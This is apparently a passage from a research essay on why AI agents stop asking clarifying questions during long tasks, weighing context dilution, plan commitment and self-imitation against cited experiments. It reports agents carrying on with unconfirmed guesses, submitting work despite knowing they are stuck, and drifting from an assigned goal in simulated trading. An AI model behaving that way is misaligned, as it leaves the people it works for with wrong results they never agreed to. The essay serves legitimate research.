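Strong models are very good at finding early facts when asked to. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of finding specific passages in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on texts of up to 1 million. A model like this could almost certainly find a sentence from step 2 in a 30,000-token context.

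But a retrieval test includes a question that identifies what to look for, while nobody asks the agent at step 30 what "Q1" means. The agent is writing about February's revenue, so the revenue figures may score much higher than its earlier doubt about the term. Good retrieval also doesn't guarantee good use of the context. In Chroma's *Context Rot*, models with near-perfect scores on simple retrieval tests became less reliable on other tasks as the input grew. Leading models in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) did well on several basic tasks but much worse when the tasks became harder.

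An experimenter could copy a run at step 30 and ask the agent which of its assumptions nobody has confirmed. If it names the quarter it assumed, it can still recall the doubt but hasn't acted on it. That could be because nothing prompted it to look back, or because it is committed to its plan.

A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis doesn't explain why an agent stays silent about gaps it finds late. If it finds at step 25 that two ledgers disagree, the conflict is among the newest text in the context and has had no time to lose influence. Dilution predicts that an agent will be less likely to ask about older gaps. At step 40, it should be less likely to ask about a gap it noticed at step 5 than about an equally important one it noticed at step 38. If it is just as unlikely to ask about both, dilution can't be the main reason.

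The hypothesis could still explain why an agent doesn't ask about new gaps. If the hint about missing details in the agent's instructions also lost influence, the agent would ask less about every gap, old or new. Compaction could also remove the hint. In the set-up that Salle and colleagues used, each compaction keeps the developer's standing instructions, but keeps the user's first message only as far as the summary repeats it. If a user writes "ask me if anything is unclear" at the start of a long job, the agent may therefore no longer have that instruction several hours later.

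## Commitment to an earlier plan

An agent can carry on with a plan that depends on a guess even when its early doubt is still in the context. Plan commitment covers three tendencies, each of which would stop an agent from asking in a different way.

### Assumptions, sunk costs and the pull to finish

An agent may treat an assumption, such as "the report covers January to March", as a fact if it does not also represent that this was a guess. It then has no reason to ask, because nothing seems to be missing. In the quarterly report example, the agent at step 30 sees a file name, a script and charts that all agree on January to March. These all come from the guess at step 2, but they look like separate pieces of evidence. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) proposes that repeated errors are harder for models to correct because each repetition suggests that the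 earlier reasoning was right.

A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can get back. To be swayed by it, the agent has to know that the gap is still open, keep track of how much work it has done, and count that work as a reason to go on. In the example, it would remember at step 30 that "Q1" might mean the fiscal quarter, but it wouldn't ask because the answer might make its table and charts worthless.

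An agent may also be more inclined to finish when it is close to the end, which requires it to represent how little work is left. At step 29, with one paragraph to write, it might skip the question because it could finish in a single step, while an answer might mean revisiting the whole job. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) lists closeness to completion and sunk costs as separate explanations for why people persist with failing projects.

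The three tendencies lead to different predictions. If the agent has mistaken its assumption for a fact, reminding it that the assumption was a guess should be enough to make it ask for help. If sunk costs matter, an agent that has taken 28 steps should ask less than one that has taken five, even if both could correct their work in six steps. If the pull to finish matters, an agent with two steps left should ask less than one with 20 left, however much each has done. Researchers can't separate the last two effects using ordinary logs, because the work left shrinks as the work done grows.

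### When it is right to continue

Changing a plan has real costs, so an agent that sticks to its plan isn't necessarily making a mistake. Let p be the probability that the plan is wrong, V the value of a correct result, R the cost of redoing the work and c the cost of asking. If a wrong result is worth nothing, the agent should ask when

p × (V − R) > c.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the manager means the fiscal quarter. A correct report is worth 1, asking a question subtracts 0.05, and each of six steps of rework subtracts 0.01. The expected gain from asking is 0.4 × (1 − 0.06), or about 0.38, which is more than the 0.05 subtracted for the question, so the agent should ask. Staying silent would be better only if the rework subtracted more than 0.875 in total.

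The 28 steps already taken don't appear in this formula. They matter only if they make the correction take more work, as they would if the agent had already emailed the report to 200 people. An experiment on sunk costs therefore has to vary the past effort while keeping the work needed for the correction the same. Otherwise an agent that sensibly avoids a laborious correction would look irrational.

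Holding on to an earlier line of thought can also protect a model from distractions. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting text at five points in models' reasoning and measured how often the models still reached the right answer. R1-Llama-8B did so in 65.5% of cases when the distraction came at the start, and in 81.5% to 93% when it came later. Three smaller models also did worst at the start, and none got steadily worse as the distraction came later. A model partway through its reasoning probably has earlier work to return to. The same persistence would hurt if that earlier work were wrong.

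### Wrong turns in conversation

The best-known evidence that models stick to early assumptions is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025). They split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving word problems. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the full instruction at once.

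Models did almost as well when they received all the pieces in one message, so the pieces themselves weren't the problem. In a further test on four of the six tasks, the user restated every piece, either at the end or at each turn.

| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
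| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Even when the final message contained every piece of information, the models scored 14 to 18 points lower than they did with the same information in a fresh conversation. Dilution is unlikely to explain this, since all the information was in the newest message. The difference was the earlier conversation, which included the models' own attempts at an answer.

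Laban and colleagues found that models proposed complete solutions too early, guessing at missing details, and then relied too heavily on those solutions. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model could later mistake for the user's requirements. Reasoning models did no better than the others, perhaps because their replies were 33% longer on average.

Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, neither of the two models tested did noticeably worse. New sentences didn't change the earlier ones, so the models could add to their translations without revising them. In the quarterly report, by contrast, one answer about the quarter would change almost everything in the report.

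The results are weaker evidence about asking, because the study scored the models' answers and not their questions. The simulated user revealed another piece of the instruction at each turn whether or not the model asked, and nobody told the models that anything was missing. The effect also appeared with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when the user split the instruction into only two pieces. If agents behave the same way, their willingness to ask might drop as soon as they adopt an assumption, instead of declining gradually over a long run.

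*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes that early assumptions are simply errors. It notes that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, though a real person probably would, and reports that models recovered much of their performance when a program rewrote the user's input to make the intention clear. The criticism is fair for ordinary conversation, but an agent that works alone for 30 steps has no one to correct it either, so simulated users who never make corrections may be fairly realistic for long runs.

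### Agents trapped by a wrong belief

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, offer a mathematical account of how an agent gets stuck. In their puzzles, the agent has to find a hidden answer by asking questions or making guesses. Its belief b gives each possible answer a probability, and its distance from the truth is

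Ψ(b) = −log b(true answer).

Ψ is zero when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as the agent gives the truth less probability. Suppose the manager means the fiscal quarter. If the agent gives this reading a 40% chance at step 2, Ψ is 0.92. If by step 30 the agent treats the calendar quarter as a fact and gives the fiscal quarter only a 5% chance, Ψ is 3.0, although nothing the agent has read supports the change.

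Zou and colleagues assume that once an agent's belief is far enough from the truth, its errors in updating that belief grow at least in proportion to Ψ. Under this assumption and some further conditions, they prove that beyond a certain value of Ψ, additional steps no longer bring the agent closer to the truth on average. They call the states beyond that value a belief-trap region. In one task, they found that the errors of two Qwen models grew roughly as assumed.

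An agent that gets stuck in these puzzles keeps asking or guessing, because it can't do anything else. In one example, the agent asks whether a man's identical twin was executed, is told "yes", and then asks almost the same question again. This is evidence that models sometimes fail to learn from answers, but it doesn't show that they stop asking. An agent with other tools might keep working on its report instead of asking.

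Sticking to an earlier plan may also affect training. When a run fails, training spreads the penalty over its steps, so a long, useless ending can make a good early question look harmful. Zou and colleagues therefore cut training runs short when they saw signs that the agent was stuck, such as guessing a number that earlier feedback had ruled out. In that number game, success rose from 61% to 91% with one training method, but only from 92% to 94% with another. Without such cuts, training might teach agents to ask fewer useful questions, but the researchers measured puzzle scores, not how often agents asked questions.

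### The "no-recovery bottleneck"

Albayaydh and colleagues use the term "no-recovery bottleneck" for agents that commit to an error deep in a long run and can't undo it. But Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who described the bottleneck in *LEAD*, found it in models that had no history to be committed to.

They tested models on puzzles with known solutions and gave them the winning strategy. In one set-up, the model made each move in a separate call that included the current position but none of the earlier moves. If it made a mistake, the next call started from the wrong position, with no sign of the mistake. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side and none with 12.

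Most moves had an error rate near zero, but a few went wrong more than half the time. On its two hardest moves, o4-mini mainly failed by leaving out one piece when it copied a long row of identical ones. The hard moves weren't especially late. In one version of the puzzle, GPT-5.2's two hardest moves came around move 16 of 195.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to give the model more context. When several attempts at a move disagree, their program has the model predict eight moves ahead, so that a mistake can show up as a later contradiction. The program solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side. Calling the model separately for each move solved none, even when each move was chosen by vote. The program catches errors before it makes a move but never takes a move back, so this result doesn't show whether a model would abandon finished work.

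These puzzles are a better analogy for an agent that has lost its doubt, for example because a summary left it out, than for one that clings to its plan.

### Sunk costs in people and models

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Research on it goes back to Staw's 1976 study, in which people played an executive dividing research money between a company's divisions. They were most likely to keep funding a division that was doing badly if they had made the original investment themselves.

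Barkett and colleagues repeated the experiment with o4-mini, 500 times in each of four conditions. The model either invested $10 million in one of two divisions or took over from an executive who had done so. It then learned how the division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. After bad results, it gave the division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first investment itself and $5.18 million if the executive had. After good results, it gave more than $14 million in either case. The model therefore gave slightly less to its own failing choice than to someone else's, which is the reverse of the human pattern.

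A later study, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B either. In nine of the 12 conditions, each with 160 responses, the effect was exactly zero, and in the others it was at most 1.9 percentage points. Naming the effect, changing the subject of the story and giving the model a different personality made no difference. The study also cites an earlier test in which the effect was negligible across eight models.

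*CogBias* (2026) cites a contrary result, in which models recommended continuing failing projects when someone mentioned the sunk costs. The cited work appears to be *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Its escalation test varies whether the model or someone else made an earlier decision, not how much anyone had spent, so it tests the effect of responsibility, as Staw's did.

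Barkett and colleagues did find strong escalation in two other experiments. In one, two copies of the model discussed the investment. They escalated in 99.2% of cases when they were equals, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In the other, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for 20 years, and it gave that division an average of 69% of the money. But the character's stock options and reputation also depended on the division, so the model may have been acting in the character's interest rather than responding to past spending. The result for equals is more worrying for teams of agents, but it comes from one model and one kind of decision.

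None of these experiments let the model ask a question, and each described the past investment in a short text. The agent with the quarterly report has 28 steps of its own work in its context, which might affect it differently. Still, if models generally tended to stick with past investments, some sign of it should have appeared in these simple cases. There is even less direct evidence for the pull to finish. The models that Laban and colleagues tested proposed final answers too soon, but in early turns, when much of the information was still to come.

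### Does planning discourage questions?

If having a plan makes an agent less willing to ask for help, an agent told to write a plan should ask less often than others. Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the 85 shortened office tasks in LHAW. CodeAct, their standard set-up, lets the agent act by writing code. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion has the agent assess its own work, and Plan & Execute has it write an explicit plan and carry it out. The table shows how often the agent asked for help under each method.

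| Prompting strategy | All tasks | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 73% | 74% | 73% | 58% |
| ReAct | 69% | 68% | 74% | 61% |
| Reflexion | 68% | 68% | 72% | 55% |
| Plan & Execute | 80% | 77% | 79% | 88% |

The agents that made plans asked for help most often. In runs where they asked at least one question, they averaged 2.5 questions, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 for the other agents. Pu and colleagues suggest that planning reveals more uncertainty, which is plausible. An agent planning a report on "Q1" has to write down which months it will use, and may then notice that nobody has told it.

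But most of the extra asking was in benign tasks, where agents could reliably work out the missing detail themselves. In outcome-critical tasks, where they needed help most, planning raised the ask rate by only 3 to 9 points. With the ask tool, planning agents succeeded in 18.4% of these tasks, about the same as CodeAct agents (17.5%).

Even the overall difference is uncertain. In the study's main results, GPT-5.2 has an ask rate of 87% on these tasks, with the same success rates as the CodeAct agents in this comparison. If both ask rates describe the same set-up, the rate can vary by 14 points for reasons unrelated to planning.

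The comparison also leaves out when the agents asked. Planning might prompt several questions at the start and then make the agent less likely to ask once it starts carrying out the plan. In that case, the ask rate would rise, but the needed-ask probability would fall with depth. The result is evidence against the idea that making a plan stops an agent from asking, but it doesn't rule out that commitment to the plan reduces asking later in the run.

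### Not noticing or not wanting to ask

An agent that hasn't noticed an error needs a different remedy from one that has noticed it but doesn't act on it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research in which models struggled to correct themselves unaided but could often fix an error once someone told them where it was. If the main problem were commitment to earlier work, pointing out the error shouldn't help so much. The finding fits the conversations that Laban and colleagues studied, where models confused their own guesses with the user's requirements.

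Some agents recognise that they are stuck and submit anyway, so failure to notice doesn't explain every case. They might be reluctant to ask, or have had little practice in going back. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses failed attempts at puzzles such as Sudoku to train models to issue a command to backtrack. The program then removes the failed steps from the context and inserts a short note about what went wrong. The model needs separate training to continue from such a note. An agent without such practice might recognise a problem and still carry on, even if it had no attachment to its work.

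Only weak evidence suggests that writing out an argument makes a model defend it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a model had to work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a structured line of reasoning, it answered correctly 85% of the time but corrected only 67% of its wrong answers when challenged. With simpler prompts, it was always wrong at first but corrected itself 95% to 100% of the time. The study appears to have used 20 runs per prompt, in which case the 67% is two out of three wrong answers.

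Tests of whether models can recover from a mistake can also fail to measure commitment if they remove the mistake first. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, restarted failed attempts from just before the first error and found that models could sometimes reach the right answer from there. Those failures were therefore avoidable, but the restarted models never had to abandon a flawed argument they had already written.

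A better test would keep the mistake in the context. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this for mathematics by cutting off a wrong answer at every tenth of its length, from 10% to 90%, and having the model continue 32 times from each point. An experimenter could cut off a report built on the wrong quarter in the same way and give the agent a tool for asking questions. Half of the copies would also receive the sentence "Nobody has confirmed which quarter the manager means."

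If only the copies without the sentence ask less at later points, the agent is failing to notice that it made a guess. If the copies with the sentence also ask less, even though an answer would still be useful enough to justify asking, they are holding back despite knowing about the gap. The sentence shouldn't suggest asking, because an agent that asks when prompted may still be unwilling to ask on its own.

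## Imitation of the agent's own earlier actions

The self-conditioning hypothesis is that an agent imitates its own earlier actions, which may include no example of asking for help. It might therefore fail to ask even if its early doubt is still in the context and it isn't committed to its plan. Unlike dilution, this could explain why an agent doesn't ask about gaps it finds late in a task, because it would be copying how it handled earlier steps, whatever those steps were about.

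### How a record becomes a set of examples

Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, and most texts continue much as they began. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model supplies the French without being told to translate. Researchers call the translated pairs few-shot examples. Markers in the context show a model which parts it wrote, but it can still treat those parts as examples to follow.

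In the quarterly report example, the context at step 30 contains more than two dozen rounds of a short comment, a tool call and a result. None of the calls is to the ask tool, so the most predictable next step is another ordinary tool call.

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found signs in models' attention patterns that models acting as agents imitate their own earlier replies. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position of its earlier replies. As the context grew, the weight on its own earlier replies rose steadily, while the weight on incoming messages stayed about the same. These patterns are consistent with imitation but don't prove it, because repetitive replies have similar words in similar places anyway.

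### Forty steps without a question

A toy model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model's expectation that its next step will be a question follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 1 and 9. The parameters act like counts, as if the model had already seen one question and nine steps without one. It therefore starts with an expectation of 1/10. After n steps that include q questions, the expectation is

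(1 + q) ÷ (10 + n).

| Steps so far | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
| 40 | 2% | 4% |
| 90 | 1% | 2% |

This is an illustration rather than a measured law, and the result depends heavily on how much weight the starting expectation has. With parameters 10 and 90, the expectation also starts at 10%, but it falls only to 7.1% after 40 steps without a question.

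In the toy model, the expectation falls fastest at the start and has halved by step 10. But in Gulati and colleagues' sessions, agents asked more often in the second quarter of the run than in the first. Imitation therefore can't be the only influence on when agents ask.

Selection could produce the same numbers even if no agent changed its behavior. If each run has its own fixed chance of asking a question at every step, and these chances follow the same Beta distribution, then the average chance among runs with no question in 40 steps is exactly 2%. The ask hazard in ordinary logs would therefore be the same whether selection or imitation caused it.

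A model might learn to imitate itself because its training text comes from many people, some of whom ask questions often and some hardly ever. Someone who has gone 40 steps without a question probably doesn't ask many, so the model would be right to predict few questions from them. If it makes the same inference from its own steps when it acts as an agent, it will ask few questions too.

Some steps without a question are better examples than others, however. A step where nothing was missing doesn't show what to do when something is. In the quarterly report example, steps 3 to 29 all leave the same gap unfilled, so they are 27 examples of carrying on despite a doubt. An agent that meets its first gap at step 25 has no such examples. If its record still makes it less likely to ask, it must be copying only the absence of questions.

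### Planted errors in a running total

The main evidence that models' earlier actions influence their later ones is about errors rather than requests for help. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The prompt supplied everything the model needed to know, so it only had to carry out the steps.

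The researchers tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes through turn 15.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

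The decline in accuracy could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes that accumulate in it. To separate the two, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves in the usual format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. A drop in accuracy since the first turn when the history has no errors suggests that length is a cause. Any further drop at turn 100 when the history has more errors must be due to the errors, because the length is the same.

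Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose.

Greater model size largely removed the effect of length, but not self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but did worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a bad one.

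These results don't show that an agent would stop asking for help, because a wrong total is always a failure, whereas not asking is often the right choice. The study's closest parallel to not asking involves reasoning before an answer, which is also optional. In a version of the task where the model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers deleted that reasoning from the earlier turns, and the model stopped reasoning completely. The study mentions this result only briefly and gives no figures for it.

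Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks, using other researchers' notes on what had gone wrong. They estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They caution that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it still lacks the same information.

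### Thinking models and shorter histories

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before each answer, didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may make it focus on succeeding at the task rather than on continuing the text. Another possible reason is that the set-up removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

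The second reason may not apply to agents, which have to consult their earlier steps to know what they have done. Even so, many agents now reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be weaker in them than in models that answer directly.

Another remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. Gemma3-12B kept its running total correct for longer when it saw fewer turns. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total to continue. In the toy model, an agent that saw only its last five steps, none of them a question, would put the chance that its next step is a question at 6.7% instead of 2%. A shorter history may therefore weaken imitation, but it may also make it easier to lose a doubt. The agent with the quarterly report would no longer see the sentence from step 2 in which it expressed its doubt.

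Wan and colleagues compared ways of limiting an agent's history in eight environments, including mazes, games and online shopping. The table shows average scores out of 100. With periodic clearing, the program lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then keeps only the latest round.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
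| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

The full history gave the lowest average score for every model. However, clearing the history also shortens the context, so these scores don't isolate the effect of imitation. GPT-4o-mini did best with the full history on two of the eight tasks, where the older steps presumably contained something useful.

Clearing too much of an agent's history can also make it answer too soon. In a test of difficult web research, agents that kept only summaries after each clearing answered before reaching the step limit in 63.7% of runs, and those answers scored 37.4 on average. Agents that also kept their last six rounds answered early in 30.8% of runs and scored 63.3. An agent that relies only on a summary may therefore guess when it should look further or ask for help.

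### Wrong counts and old replies

A single planted error can also persist. In the ledger task described earlier, Serval changed one of Qwen3-8B's own lines around step 100 to make the count 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong count in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

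Serval warns that calling this "pattern continuation" reads too much into it. The model's previous line was its only convenient source for the count, so the model may have been using that line as information rather than imitating it. The reminder's success suggests that a clear, recent statement can outweigh the record.

In conversations, imitation is hard to tell apart from commitment to an earlier plan. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o classified the causes of wrong final answers and attributed 70% to 90% of these errors to the tested model's earlier replies. The final answer resembled the previous reply about as closely in successful conversations as in failed ones. Copying the form of the previous reply would produce this result, and so would continuing to treat its content as correct.

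### Goal drift in trading agents

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, more closely resemble long agent runs. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. In one version, the agent had to maximise profits for a while before returning to its main goal of minimising carbon emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents failed to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more reliable than the others and drifted only slightly, even after 64 steps.

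The researchers then tested whether length or the pattern of earlier actions caused the drift. In the length test, they replaced the profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than after a real profit phase, with one exception among the measures for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the pattern test, they kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these random replies.

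Arike and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching matters more than distance from the instructions, but they call the result of the pattern test only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. The length test was also easy because it used one repeated token, which a model can ignore more easily than pages of varied text.

In the pattern test, an agent that copied the random strings would call no tools, and the scoring would count this as maximum drift. The higher scores may therefore come partly from agents that stopped using tools because their record no longer contained any tool calls. An agent whose record contains no call to the ask tool might not use that tool for the same reason, though its record would still contain calls to other tools.

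Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. All except GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure to abandon it. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Thinking helped unevenly, and the thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.

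Another test used each model's own history. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers changed the original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the thinking version of Claude, the GPT models and both versions of Gemini usually did. Standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had followed another model's bad example but did not follow its own earlier actions, so the details of the set-up seem to matter a great deal.

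The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room where the agents had to put patients in order. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from a GPT-4o-mini run under the same kind of pressure. If asking for help behaves like goal-following, a model that normally asks might ask less after taking over a run without questions, but this would vary by model and task.

### A habit learned in training

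A rival explanation is that agents learn in training to ask for help less often late in a run. Suppose a model's training runs contain a question at 10% of first steps and 2% of fortieth steps. The model may then ask with a probability of 2% at step 40, even if it has asked many questions earlier in the run. It would have to recognise roughly how far along it is from the text, for example from the number of tool results or a half-finished report.

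For this to happen, late questions must be rarer in training than early ones. If the training tasks came with complete instructions, questions would be useless at every step, and the model would learn to ask few from the start. The agent would be more likely to ask less as a task went on if, in the training runs, people settled the requirements first and then left the agent to work.

The most direct evidence would be the number of questions at each step of the runs that developers use for training, but developers seldom publish this data for leading models. Questions are rare in logs from public coding projects, but the published figures don't break them down by step, and nothing indicates that developers trained leading models on similar logs.

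Studies of imitation show that training can override an agent's tendency to repeat its earlier actions. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier reasoning from the history, one model stopped reasoning. The Qwen3 thinking models also had no reasoning in their histories, but they continued to reason because reinforcement learning had taught them to do so at every turn. Training could presumably also teach an agent to ask, or not to ask, regardless of what it did earlier. But asking is harder to teach than a step the model takes every time, because the agent has to recognise when a question is needed.

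Training can also weaken a model's tendency to copy its earlier actions. Wan and colleagues had models choose actions with a long and a short history, then trained them to prefer the actions chosen with the short one, adjusting only 0.4% of the parameters. In Qwen3-8B, the attention pattern associated with copying weakened by about 11%, and the average score with periodic clearing rose from 68.9 to 72.5. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose only from 59.2 to 59.8. These results don't show that ordinary training teaches agents to stay silent late in a run.

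Both explanations can be true. In the toy model, training would determine the starting expectation and how much weight it has against the record, and the agent's own steps would then change that expectation.

### Does one question make another more likely?

If agents imitate themselves, an early question should make later ones more likely. In the toy model, a question at step 2 raises the expected chance of asking to 2/12, or 17%, higher than before the run began. By step 40 it has fallen to 4%, still twice what it would be without the question. A developer could then keep an agent willing to ask by having it ask something early.

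The answer to an agent's first question can make a second question less likely, either by supplying the only missing information or by discouraging further questions. A second question is therefore evidence that the agent is imitating its first only if other information is still missing and the answer didn't itself prompt the second question.

Differences between models can't show whether agents imitate their own earlier actions. In the 300 unscripted sessions, GPT-5.2 asked repeat questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't, but each model may simply have its own fixed tendency to ask. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of asking at every step, another has a 0.5% chance, and a researcher pools equal numbers of their runs. The average chance of asking at a later step is then 4.5% in runs with a question in the first ten steps and 2.2% in runs without one, even though the early question has no effect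 on later asking.

Comparing sessions of the same model gives better evidence of imitation, but still not enough. GPT-5.2's 89 questions were slightly clustered, as imitation predicts. They fell in 52 of its 100 sessions, and a random spread would have reached about 59. Claude's 23 questions were less clustered than chance would predict. It never asked twice in one session, although a random spread would have put at least two questions in the same session about 94% of the time. Both patterns could have other causes. Some of the seven tasks may have prompted more questions than others, which would explain the clustering, and a useful first answer would explain why Claude never asked again. To rule out both explanations, an experimenter would have to add a question to one of two otherwise identical histories and make sure the agent still lacked the same information in each.

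## Telling step count, context length and partial progress apart

By step 30 of the quarterly report, the agent has made about 30 calls, filled 30,000 tokens of context and finished most of the document. If it is less willing to ask than it was at step 3, any of these could be the reason. Each corresponds loosely to one of the proposed causes. Dilution should increase with the amount of text, plan commitment with the amount of work that depends on a guess, and self-conditioning with the number of steps without a question.

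### Why ordinary logs can't separate them

Every tool call adds text, and most calls also move the work forward, so the three measures of depth rise together. A researcher would usually try to separate them with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the needed-ask probability at a given step, the model could be

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × steps + b₂ × tokens + b₃ × progress + k + u.

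Progress runs from 0 to 1, k is a constant for each kind of gap, and u is a constant for each task. The left-hand side is the log odds of asking.

Suppose p falls from 30% at the start to 20% at step 30, when the report is nearly done. The log odds fall from −0.85 to −1.39, a drop of 0.54. If each step adds exactly 1,000 tokens, the regression fits the data about equally well whether we attribute the drop to steps (−0.018 per step), tokens (−0.018 per thousand), progress (−0.54 over the whole job) or any mixture of them.

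Real steps vary in length, which helps a little in separating the effects of step count and context length. If steps and tokens have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each estimated effect is 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation, so the researcher needs about ten times as many runs for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.99, she needs about 50 times as many. These figures hold for a linear regression with two measures, and roughly for this one.

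Public collections such as SWE-chat might supply enough runs, but the remaining variation isn't random. An agent may open a 20,000-token file because it is looking for a missing detail, so its context can grow fastest when it most needs help. An agent that takes many steps without progress is probably stuck. Compaction separates context length from step count and progress more abruptly, since the context might shrink from 180,000 tokens to 20,000 between two steps while the files stay the same. But the summary also removes most of the record of the agent's actions, and possibly its doubts. If the agent then asks for help more often, the researcher can't tell which of these changes was responsible.

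The constants for tasks and kinds of gap matter because only long tasks reach step 40. If long tasks prompt fewer questions, the difference would look like an effect of depth in a regression without those constants. The best time to receive an answer also seems to depend largely on the task. Gulati and colleagues compared how the value of an answer changed over a run and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 between models that had attempted the same tasks. The researcher might also need a separate depth effect for each kind of gap, because Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about goals lose their value sooner than answers about inputs.

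Progress is the hardest term to define. The share of the job finished combines effort spent, effort left and the work that depends on a guess. Each of these matters to a different version of plan commitment, so entering them separately would be more accurate, but they are also closely correlated with one another.

### Nearby experiments on task success

Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* comes closest to separating these factors experimentally, though it measures task success rather than how often agents ask for help. It includes three synthetic tasks: keeping account balances, tracking a variable and editing a short string. Nine models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, carried out the same operations under three conditions: one instruction per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all the instructions in a single turn.

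With the full history, the log odds of success fell by 0.44 each time the number of operations doubled. They fell by 0.69 with the shortened history and by 0.40 with a single turn. Mittal concludes that step count, not context length, causes the decline, since shortening the context made it steeper.

The success of models that took only a single turn fell at about the same rate, so the number of turns can't be the main cause either. All three set-ups had the same number of dependent operations, which is closer to the amount of work than to the number of calls. Shortening the history doesn't isolate context length, because it also removed the model's earlier reasoning, which it may have needed.

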